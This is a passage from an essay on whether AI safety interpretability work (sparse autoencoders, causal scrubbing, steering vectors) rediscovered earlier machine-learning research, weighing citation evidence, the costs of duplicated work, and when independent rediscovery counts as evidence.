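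Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, took up that suggestion within months. Classical sparse coding finds f by solving a new optimisation problem for every x. A sparse autoencoder instead learns to compute f in one step, by multiplying x by a matrix, adding an offset and applying ReLU, and then reconstructs x as Df. The three researchers tried this method on artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions and recovered the features almost exactly. The result surprised them, although they cited a textbook proof that a penalty of this kind can recover the original features. They also cited Olshausen and Field, and disentanglement researchers who had independently shown in 2022 that autoencoders can recover the features behind their data.

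Two larger studies followed in the autumn of 2023, less than three weeks apart. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied small open models. They called the task equivalent to a well-known problem, citing Olshausen and Field, and described Yun's approach as similar to theirs. One of their interim reports, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, uses the older name, sparse coding, in its title.

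In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. They called the problem "mathematically identical" to dictionary learning, which is computer scientists' name for sparse coding. They credited earlier work by Faruqui, Arora and Yun, and by Subramanian and colleagues, who had already used the same tool, a sparse autoencoder, on word embeddings.

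Bricken and colleagues appear to misdescribe the features that Yun's group found. They call the set undercomplete, meaning it has fewer directions than dimensions, but Yun and colleagues describe their dictionary as typically overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues argue that overcompleteness makes their problem very different from earlier attempts at sparse disentanglement. If Yun's dictionary was overcomplete too, it was a closer precedent than they suggest.

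The two 2023 papers came from groups that had been in touch, though the papers might look like independent, simultaneous discoveries. Sharkey is a co-author of Cunningham's paper, and in its earlier post, Conjecture thanks Trenton Bricken for comments. Bricken and his co-authors call the other project a parallel investigation by colleagues, and credit Sharkey's group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches.

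None of this addresses Casper's complaint, which was about disentanglement. He made it in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, where he granted that Elhage and colleagues had discussed the disentanglement literature much more thoroughly than earlier papers had. He criticized two papers by Olah and colleagues, from 2017 and 2020, which described neurons with several unrelated meanings but said little about entanglement. He also pointed to a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe on "distributed coding", in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Anthropic later took up that older tradition in *Distributed Representations* (2023). In the full note, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, its researchers claim no novelty and say they may have missed important earlier work.

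Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so the old and new problems do differ. Bricken and colleagues found one reason training can produce such neurons. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts the right word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three words, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82). If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69). Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

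It is less clear whether Olah's group reached superposition without Arora's paper. Elhage and colleagues describe two parallel lines of thought, one about word embeddings and one about neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. But they also say that Gabriel Goh explored Arora's idea in more detail, and Goh co-wrote the 2020 paper in which Olah's group used the term "superposition", so the idea could easily have reached the group through him.

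Of the five categories, this case is closest to renaming with citation, though the full citations came late. By 2022 the safety researchers were citing their predecessors and adding work of their own, first the toy models and then the large-scale application to language models. Later tests took up the separate question of whether the resulting features are more useful than simpler tools. The literatures have since partly merged, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) presents superposition, compressed sensing and sparse coding as parts of a single theory.

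### Swapping activations

Activation patching means swapping one of a model's internal activations for another. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard example, in which a language model reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". If the text mentions Vanessa instead of Bob, the model should continue with "Vanessa". A researcher runs the model on the Vanessa version and saves one layer's activations, then runs it on the Bob version with part of that layer overwritten by the saved activations. If the prediction changes from "Bob" to "Vanessa", that part of the layer carries information about who gets the snack.

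Cunningham's team combined the two parts of this history by swapping individual features from their sparse autoencoders. They had to swap fewer features to change the model's prediction than when they split up the activations with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to find out whether a treatment works through some intermediate step. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a model may prefer "she" to "he", and changing "nurse" to "man" reverses the preference. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it would have had for "man", and measured how much the preference changed. This is activation patching, and Cunningham and colleagues cite Vig's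 paper for it.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford were making the same kind of swap, which they later called an interchange intervention. Both groups posted their first papers on it in April 2020, so it looks like a simultaneous discovery. But both groups were NLP researchers, and the safety community had no part in it.

Geiger's group built a theory called causal abstraction on these swaps. A researcher writes down a small program that the network might be running, matches each variable in the program to a part of the network, and makes the same swap in both. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces a score called interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the program and the network give the same output. This test is meant to catch networks that give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

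Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, posted *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. The method has the same purpose and also depends on swapping activations. One of its examples is a network that reads three numbers. The proposed explanation is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B checks whether the second does, and component D outputs yes if either check succeeds, regardless of the third number.

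A causal abstraction test of this explanation can include swaps that should change the network's answer. Suppose the input is (2, 1, 9), so both checks fail, but we replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4). According to the explanation, A's check now passes, so the network's output should change from no to yes. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because it only makes swaps that should not change the behaviour. It can replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with the one on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 both exceed 3, and it can replace any activation that depends only on the third number with its value on any other input. It makes as many of these replacements at once as the explanation allows, then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

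Redwood applied the method to induction heads, the components that continue a repeated pattern. The usual simple account of how they work preserved 35 per cent of a small model's performance, which rose to 86 per cent after the team added several pathways to the account. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its core contribution was to give a single number for a whole explanation. He admitted that he didn't really know what the numbers meant, and said that the disappointing results had helped persuade his group to give up interpretability research.

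Readers immediately noticed the resemblance to the Stanford work. One reply under Redwood's post called the two algorithms "pretty different". Another reader listed the differences and judged them to be "differences in implementation of fundamentally the same idea". After helping to write a fuller comparison, that reader still held this view but had come to think that the choice of swaps mattered more than it first seemed.

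*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) also covers a third approach and shows that each method accepts some explanations that another rejects. Garriga-Alonso had also worked on causal scrubbing. An extreme case is an explanation that carries the whole input forward and counts every detail as important. No two different inputs are then equivalent, so causal scrubbing has no swaps to make and accepts the explanation, although it explains nothing. The Stanford method rejects it. Causal scrubbing also compares average performance, so an improvement on some inputs can hide damage on others, whereas the Stanford method checks every output separately.

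Causal scrubbing is also stricter than an ordinary swap when a component feeds two later parts of the network. It can send each part that component's activation from a different input, which an ordinary swap can't do. This lets it test more specific claims about which path the information takes, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Some of the other differences soon disappeared. The early Stanford papers made one swap at a time, but *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (January 2023) allows several at once. It also proves that causal mediation analysis and circuit-based explanations are special cases of causal abstraction. Causal mediation is about the simplest explanation the theory allows, a chain of three variables in which the input affects a mediator and the mediator affects the output. Geiger's group later extended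 the theory to causal scrubbing.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) organises the field the other way round, treating causal mediation analysis as the general framework and comparing neurons, whole layers and larger subgraphs as candidate mediators. Both schemes make it easier to see that the methods overlap, but a shared formalism can't show who learned from whom.

Citations offer partial evidence of whether safety researchers reached their ideas independently. Redwood's post compares causal scrubbing with ablation, which deletes or scrambles a component, and with causal tracing, which corrupts a network's activations with noise and restores them one by one. The paper on causal tracing had built on Vig's, so the mediation literature had reached Redwood at least indirectly. The post does not cite Geiger, but it says that research on the task with Alice and Bob strongly inspired causal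 scrubbing.

Redwood's team knew the Stanford work and forgot to cite it, which rules out independent rediscovery. They still may not have taken the idea from Geiger, and in their post they name another inspiration. The two methods are best described as a partial match. Both test an explanation by swapping activations between inputs, but they choose different swaps and score the results differently.

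### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change what it writes. Like sparse coding, it relies on the idea that directions can carry meaning. Arithmetic on word embeddings is an older, related technique, in which taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters introduced steering vectors for language models in a 2022 paper for the ACL community. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and used gradient descent to find a vector that, when added to the model's hidden activations, made it produce a target sentence. These vectors reproduced English sentences almost perfectly. They also subtracted the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the average for positive ones to get an offset that made a negative review more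 positive.

Alexander Turner and colleagues came to the subject from AI safety. In early 2023 they were studying a small network that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. They subtracted its activations on a maze without cheese from its activations on the same maze with cheese, and found that they could use the difference to make the mouse largely ignore the cheese. They then tried this on a larger version of GPT-2. To make it more loving, for example, they subtracted its activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on the word "Love", multiplied the difference by a constant, and added the result to its activations as it read a new prompt. The altered model would continue the prompt "I hate you because" with something affectionate.

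The two methods make the same intervention but find the vector differently. Subramani's group needed an optimisation for each sentence, whereas Turner's needed only two short runs of the model and a subtraction. Turner's method therefore takes much less computation and lets a user choose a direction just by writing two prompts. But Subramani's offset for reviews was also a difference between two kinds of text, so the methods are more alike than they look from the algorithms alone.

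Turner and colleagues acknowledged the precedent in the abstract of their August 2023 paper, where they cited Subramani's group by name and contrasted the group's vectors, which were learned, with their own. They also kept the term "steering vector", though they called their method "activation addition" and the wider subject "activation engineering".

This case is also closest to renaming with citation, though Turner's team added a new and simpler way of getting the vectors. The maze experiments suggest that the team may have reached the central idea independently and found the earlier paper afterwards. If so, they rediscovered the idea and corrected this before publishing by citing the earlier paper. The citation would look the same either way, so it can't show which happened.

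A third group, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard, posted similar work in June 2023, a few weeks after Turner's first forum post on language models. They shifted a model's activations to make its answers more truthful. One of the directions they tried was the difference between average activations on true and false statements. Geiger's *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability* covers this difference-in-means method alongside causal mediation and causal abstraction, using the example question "How was your sister's wedding?", which could be answered "Wonderful!" or "Horrible." Most research projects take longer than a few weeks, so Li's group and Turner's may have discovered the version that needs little computation simultaneously, although we would need to know who had talked to whom.

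### Three verdicts

| Case | Main earlier work | Later work from the safety community | Evidence of contact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition and sparse autoencoders | Olshausen and Field; Arora and colleagues; Yun and colleagues | Elhage and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues; Bricken and colleagues | Extensive citations by 2022; Goh worked on both lines | Renaming with citation, plus new experiments |
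| Causal intervention | Vig and colleagues; Geiger and colleagues | Redwood Research | No citation of Geiger, but a developer said that they knew the work | Partial match, and not independent |
| Steering vectors | Subramani and colleagues | Turner and colleagues | Citation in the abstract; possible separate route through the maze experiments | Renaming with citation, plus a simpler method; independence uncertain |

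None of the three cases is clearly an independent rediscovery, which is what critics most often allege. In each case the safety researchers knew about the earlier work by the time they published or soon afterwards, and they changed something. This reflects better on them than Casper's word "reinvented" implies, but it also weakens any claim that their results independently confirm the older ones.

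Citations don't reliably show what earlier work researchers knew. Redwood's team knew work that they didn't cite. A citation also doesn't prove that the author knew the earlier work when they had the idea, because people usually write the related-work section last. After Elhage and colleagues published in September 2022, readers told them about further connections to prior work, and they added a list of these to the online paper. Anyone who takes the whole list as evidence of what they knew at publication will overestimate how much they had read.

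A reference list alone can't show whether researchers missed earlier work or chose not to cite it, but knowing what they searched for can help. When Cunningham's team announced their results on a forum, a reader listed several papers about training networks to be sparse and interpretable, none of which the team had cited. A team member replied that they had searched a fair amount, but only for sparse coding and other ways of decomposing activations, and that the list revealed a big hole in their knowledge.

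Conversation leaves even fewer traces. We know that Bricken had read Conjecture's draft only because the post thanks him, and we know of Goh's part in the history of superposition only because he wrote papers on both sides of it. A remark at a seminar would have left no record. The researchers' own accounts help, but their memories are no more reliable than Freud's. Dated drafts, code repositories and emails from the months before publication would be much better evidence, and for recent work most of them probably still exist.

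## What do duplicated work and missing citations cost?

Duplication and missing citations may do harm, even though the three interpretability cases don't show that safety researchers were unaware of earlier work. Researchers can spend time on results that already exist, or repeat mistakes that others have learned to avoid. Earlier authors can lose credit. Later readers may be unable to find or combine results published in different literatures under different names.

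Of these four harms, only the loss of credit has a good direct measurement, which comes from structural biology. Several studies have measured how old cited papers are and which fields they come from, which is indirect evidence about what readers find. Experiments on sparse autoencoders show what researchers missed by leaving out a comparison, but nobody has estimated that loss in months or money. Nor has anyone measured how much time AI safety researchers lose to duplication.

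### Lost time

Duplication rates from other sciences allow a rough guess at the time lost. If a project takes 120 working days and has a 2.5 per cent chance of duplicating another, the average loss is three days per project, even if the duplicate is worthless. But that rate covers only near-simultaneous work. If a fifth of projects repeated something already in print, the average loss would be 24 days. Nobody knows which figure is closer for AI safety.

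The best-known case of plain waste comes from medicine. In 1994 Mary Tai published a method in *Diabetes Care* for finding the area under a glucose curve. Clinicians measure a patient's blood glucose several times after a sugar drink, and the area under the curve summarises the response. Tai divided the area between consecutive readings into a rectangle and a triangle, then added up the pieces. This is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus. Babylonian astronomers used a version of it to track Jupiter more than 2,000 years ago.

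Readers wrote in to say so, and one letter was titled "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule". Tai replied that she had worked the method out independently in 1981, that colleagues who used it had wanted something to cite, and that it relied on rectangles and triangles, not trapezoids. But the rectangle and triangle together have the same area as the trapezoid. If glucose rises from 5 to 7 units over 30 minutes, the rectangle has an area of 5 × 30 = 150 and the triangle ½ × 2 × 30 = 30, for a total of 180. The trapezoid has an area of 30 × (5 + 7)/2 = 180.

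Tai probably lost little time on the derivation. Reviewers, editors and letter writers spent more time on it, and hundreds of later papers cite the article for a rule that needs no citation. Her abstract also reported that other formulas researchers used were wrong by a wide margin. If so, some of her readers did need the rule, but they could have found it years earlier in a calculus textbook.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

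Repeating a mistake can waste far more effort than repeating a derivation. Casper had objected that Anthropic did not compare sparse autoencoders with existing techniques. In early 2025, three teams published comparisons of sparse autoencoders with older or simpler methods.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on two tasks, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The 500 concepts came from a public list of sparse autoencoder features labelled by a language model. In the detection task, a method had to tell whether a passage contained a concept. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering task, a method had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept,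 relevance to the request and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
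| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The word-count method detected concepts much better than the sparse autoencoder did, even though it uses nothing from inside the model. It had an unfair advantage, because a language model wrote the test passages and such text has statistical quirks that word counts can pick up. Most of the sparse autoencoder's shortfall came from poor labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used 144 training examples to choose the best feature for each concept, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917.

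The steering results are harder to excuse. Asking the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as using the sparse autoencoder, and better labelled data for choosing features didn't help. But the older techniques also did badly. Difference in means, the method behind many steering vectors, scored 0.239, and the linear probe did worse than the sparse autoencoder.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) focused on detection. Their 113 datasets covered questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained some probes on sparse autoencoder features and others directly on the model's activations, using five standard methods such as logistic regression. They expected the features to help most in difficult conditions, with few examples, classes of very unequal size,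 wrong labels or test data unlike the training data.

To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and uses the winner, then asked whether adding sparse autoencoders to the options would improve the results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose the sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly. With few examples or unequal classes, adding it brought no meaningful improvement. With wrong labels or changed test data, the team compared it directly with logistic regression, and it did no better. One feature scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, but only 0.64 after the team translated the text into French.

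Kantamneni and colleagues also worked out why Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders on one dataset in 2024. The Anthropic probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. The baseline likewise used the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations, which works badly because single coordinates rarely mean anything.

Sparse autoencoder probes beat baseline probes on 2.2 per cent of datasets when both read only the last word or word fragment of the prompt. They won on 19.6 per cent when they alone could use the whole prompt, but on 8.7 per cent after the researchers built a baseline that could also use the whole prompt sensibly. The researchers' forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes this as a pattern in which promising results disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

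The third team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tried to detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

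The DeepMind team then deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues speculated that the interpretability community had over-invested in them, though they still expected the method to have some uses. This opinion is the closest thing in the literature to an estimate of wasted time.

### Whether ignorance was to blame

These results support Casper's demand for comparisons, but they are weaker evidence that insularity was the cause. Logistic regression is standard textbook material in machine learning, and safety researchers had been using differences in means since at least 2023. They knew these simpler tools but mostly didn't compare them with the new one. Kantamneni's team did its research in a training programme for alignment researchers, and Neel Nanda was a senior author on both that paper and the DeepMind post, so much of the correction came from inside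 the safety community. About 15 months passed between Anthropic's first large study in October 2023 and these tests. Earlier comparisons might have saved part of that time, but some of the work went into building the public autoencoders that the tests relied on.

In defence of sparse autoencoders, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the detection and steering tests both start from a concept the researcher has already named. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody has thought to name. For example, a researcher might look for features that predict clicks on news headlines to learn what makes people click. A linear probe can't easily answer that question, because the researcher must first choose a concept to train it on. Peng and colleagues also explain that autoencoders should do worse at detection because their features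 come from an imperfect reconstruction of the activations, and so contain less information than the activations do.

The evidence on discovery is mixed but gives this defence some support. Kantamneni's team found that in one dataset for telling human from AI-written text, the AI text tended to end in a full stop and the human text in a space. They noticed this flaw because a sparse autoencoder feature that responded to punctuation was good at telling the two apart. They then showed that logistic regression could have revealed the same flaw, if someone had run it over a large body of text and looked at where it responded most. Smith's team similarly discovered, through a feature for question marks, that only their harmless examples contained questions. They doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

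New results in 2026 also weakened the case against steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that bad feature labels had hurt its earlier results. They labelled features by matching them to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, although prompting remained better. The comparison favours the autoencoder, since Jørgensen and Hansen picked its most promising features, whereas Wu's team had drawn 500 concepts from the list. Still, it shows that the negative result was partly due to bad labels, which made steering look worse than it is.

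### Tests on random networks

Another test has a clearer precedent outside AI safety. In 2018 interpretability researchers working on vision relied heavily on saliency maps, which highlight important pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the model had learned. They replaced the model's trained weights with random ones in one check, and trained the model on data with shuffled labels in the other. A map that explains what a model has learned should change in both cases.

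Some methods produced much the same maps anyway. Adebayo and colleagues compared these methods to edge detectors, which outline the objects in a picture without any training. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. A network trained on handwritten digits with random labels could classify digits no better than chance, but many methods still produced a sensible-looking explanation of a zero.

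In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) cite this precedent and apply the idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. They scored each feature with two language model calls. The first described the texts that activated the feature, and the second used that description to judge which words in new examples would activate it. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

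A random network can yield interpretable features because it still gives each word a consistent internal pattern. An autoencoder can learn to recognise the pattern for "tasks" or "small", and such a feature is very easy to describe. When the researchers gave a word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

This verdict is milder than the one on saliency maps. A map that stays the same when the weights change can't show what the model learned. In Heap's experiment, the features changed and only the scores stayed similar. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, whereas features from random models remained tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues conclude that the score isn't enough evidence of learned computation, but say this doesn't mean the autoencoders find nothing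 in trained models.

Knowing the 2018 paper would probably not have brought the test much sooner, because Anthropic had already run one in 2023. Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer models in their first large study, and the scores distinguished them well. Heap's team also found lower scores for random networks when the models were small. If the safety researchers made a mistake, it was relying on a reassuring result from a tiny model as they moved to larger ones. A reader of Adebayo's paper might have insisted on repeating the check for each new model, but might equally have thought the 2023 result was enough.

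*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger case of a forgotten warning. Sharkey's group recovered artificial features in 2022, but used only twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many features as dimensions, which is closer to how people use the method, and made some features much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent.

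Mathematicians and computer scientists who studied sparse coding had given reasons to expect this. Korznikov's team cites papers from 2012 to 2015 showing that finding the right dictionary is computationally hard, and that without strong conditions the data may not determine which dictionary is right. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct the data well without recovering the true features. Sharkey's group had cited a proof that recovery can succeed, so they knew some of the older literature, but their easy artificial data gave them little reason to worry about the proof's conditions. Researchers seem to have run into a known problem again, though nobody can say how much of the later work would have changed had they remembered it.

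Korznikov's team also tested real language models, and those results are less damaging than the headline numbers. In one baseline, each feature's direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and worked equally well for editing facts in a model, such as which country Paris is in.

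But a similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn. The activations had 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. Adding 0.8 of the starting direction to 0.6 of the feature's direction gives a vector of length one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This vector meets the constraint, yet its similarity to the feature is 0.6. The baseline isn't really random if it can align this well with real features.

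The random baselines are worryingly good, but training does add something. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the features reproduced 57 per cent of the variation instead of 85 per cent, and the editing score fell from 0.72 to about 0.55. Only the score for identifying a concept from a single feature stayed close, at 0.69 against 0.72. Across all their models and baselines, normal training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature identification and in 20 of 30 on editing.

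### Lost credit

The best evidence on credit concerns scientists who were narrowly beaten to a result. In *Scooped!*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used confidential deposits in the structural biologists' data bank to find pairs of teams that had solved the same protein structure without seeing each other's results. They then compared the teams whose structures became public first with the teams that came second.

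The penalty for being scooped was much smaller than the structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed had expected. The second team was about 2.5 per cent less likely to publish at all and 18 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal. Its paper received about 20 per cent fewer citations than the winner's, or about 44 per cent of the pair's total.

The effect on publication is small because a team that has deposited a structure has finished most of the work and only needs to find a journal. A second structure can also be useful, since it may be sharper or show the protein bound to a different molecule. Scientists may expect a larger effect because they remember famous races, in which one team won a prize and the other received little recognition.

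These figures are a poor guide to rediscovery several years later. The researchers who lost the race to publish in Hill and Stein's study could show that they had done the work independently, and editors could treat the two papers as companions. Someone who repeats a result from five years ago can't make that argument, so a reviewer who recognises the result may reject the paper outright. But if no reviewer recognises it, the second discoverer may lose nothing.

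Hill and Stein measured what the second team loses, whereas the complaint in AI safety, from Belinkov and other NLP researchers, is that the first team goes uncited. One missing reference does an author little harm. The harm is greater when the newer paper becomes the standard citation and researchers who build on it leave out the older one, as happened to Linnainmaa with backpropagation. Measuring this harm would require comparing citations to the neglected papers with citations to similar papers that had no famous successor. Nobody appears to have done this for interpretability.

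### What later readers can't find

Missing citations also affect readers, who use reference lists to find older work. Three studies of citations in NLP suggest that these lists now include a smaller share of it. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 NLP papers. About 62 per cent of the works they cited were from the preceding five years, and only about 17 per cent were more than ten years old. The median age of cited works rose from 1990 to 2014 and then began to fall.

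Growth explains part of this pattern. If a field doubles in size every five years, half of its papers are less than five years old, so a researcher who cited them at random would cite many recent ones. With a doubling time of about 3.6 years, random citation alone would produce the 62 per cent. But Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Citation Amnesia*, compared 20 fields using about 240 million papers and concluded that growth in publication didn't directly account for the decline. In NLP, the average age of citations had fallen by 12.8 per cent from its peak, and in machine learning by 5.5 per cent. Machine learning, whose members accused safety researchers of ignoring five years of work, has itself been shifting away from citing older work faster than most fields.

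NLP has also drawn less on other fields. In *We Are Who We Cite* (2023), Wahle and colleagues used an index that is zero when all citations go to a single field and rises as they spread more evenly across fields. The index for NLP papers fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. Fewer than 8 per cent of these papers' citations went to linguistics, and fewer than 3 per cent each to mathematics and psychology.

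These studies measure how often researchers cite old or distant work, not how often they duplicate it. A researcher can cite only recent papers and still do something new, or cite a classic from 1970 and still repeat a result from 2015. Some old papers go uncited because their results have become common knowledge, as the trapezoidal rule had before 1994. The figures show that researchers have fewer chances to notice a precedent, but they don't measure how many precedents researchers miss.

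Korznikov's 2026 paper is a small example of how the link to earlier work can weaken. Its title closely echoes that of Adebayo's 2018 paper, and it applies the same principle of comparing a method with a randomised version, but it does not cite Adebayo. It does cite Heap's paper, which cites Adebayo, so a reader can still reach the original in two steps.

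## When does a second, independent arrival count as evidence?

Duplicated work is less wasteful if the second discovery gives people a better reason to believe the first. That depends on what they want to confirm. Two groups that "found the same thing" may have found the same empirical result, the same concept or the same problem.

If a second team repeats a measurement and gets a similar figure, that supports the original claim. Concepts aren't true or false in the way empirical results are. A concept such as the steering vector matters if it helps researchers to explain or do something. If a second group with a similar job comes up with the same concept, that is some evidence that the concept suits the job. It is much weaker evidence that the problem is important, because people also choose problems that are fashionable, fundable or easy.

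Most of the alleged rediscoveries in AI safety involve concepts and methods, so they are mainly evidence about usefulness. Usefulness is some evidence of truth, since a concept often works because it matches something real, but a useful concept can still be false. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) gives the example of early chemical models based on phlogiston, which sometimes predicted well although their account of burning was false.

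Independent agreement can support one claim about a model but not another. In ecology, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently analysed the same equations for populations of predators and prey. This is decent evidence that the equations are a useful way to think about predation. The equations also predict that both populations will rise and fall for ever, but Weisberg (2005) explains in *Robustness Analysis* that this prediction disappears after a slight change, such as adding a limit on how many prey the habitat can support. Their shared equations left out that limit, so Lotka and Volterra's agreement was no evidence that real populations oscillate for ever.

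### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose one group has published an idea and a second group now has it too. Let a be the chance that the second group would reach the idea by itself if the idea is good, and b the chance that it would do so if the idea is bad. Let c be the chance that the second group took the idea from the first, whether the idea is good or not.

If the idea is good, the second group ends up with it with probability c + (1 − c)a. If the idea is bad, the probability is c + (1 − c)b. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the second arrival favours the idea, is therefore

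(c + (1 − c)a) / (c + (1 − c)b).

Someone who starts with even odds that the idea is good should multiply those odds by this ratio. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the results are:

| Chance of copying (c) | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the idea is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 51% |

The possibility of copying weakens the evidence most when few people would think of the idea on their own, because copying is then a likelier explanation for the match. Suppose a is 0.06 and b is 0.02. The ratio is still 3 if copying is impossible, but a 10 per cent chance of copying cuts it to 1.31. With the original, larger values of a and b, the same chance of copying leaves a ratio of 2.29.

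The formula applies when people copy bad ideas as readily as good ones. If they copy good ideas more readily, copying is also weak evidence that an idea is good. For example, if the chance of copying is 0.6 for a good idea and 0.4 for a bad one, the ratio is 0.84/0.52, or about 1.6. But this evidence comes from the second group's approval of the idea, which a citation would have shown just as well.

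### Mistakes in common

Even when nobody copied, the second arrival may be weak evidence. Researchers who share teachers, software and textbooks can make the same mistake separately. Suppose that a habit common to both groups has a 50 per cent chance of leading the second group to the idea, whether or not the idea is good. The habit then has the same effect in the formula as copying did, and the ratio is again 1.33.

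The philosopher William Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) gave the classic account of both the benefit and this danger. He called a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring it. His argument for robustness rests on arithmetic. A ten-step argument has only a 35 per cent chance of containing no error if each step is 90 per cent reliable. But the chance that three separate arguments all fail is only one in a thousand if each has a 10 per cent chance of failing and they fail independently.

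The calculation assumes independence, and Wimsatt gave an example where that assumption was false. Biologists had built mathematical models of group selection, which is natural selection acting on whole groups of organisms. Nearly all the models predicted that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then tested group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory and found that it could overpower opposing selection on individuals.

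Wade re-examined twelve of the models and found five widely used assumptions that were biologically wrong. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Each assumption alone made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction have a much larger effect.

The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so a shared wish to dismiss it can't explain the result. Wimsatt blamed the habit of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals. Agreement between AI safety and mainstream machine learning may likewise not confirm a finding, because two communities can simplify a problem in the same way even if they have different motives and dislike each other's conclusions.

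### What agreement between models can prove

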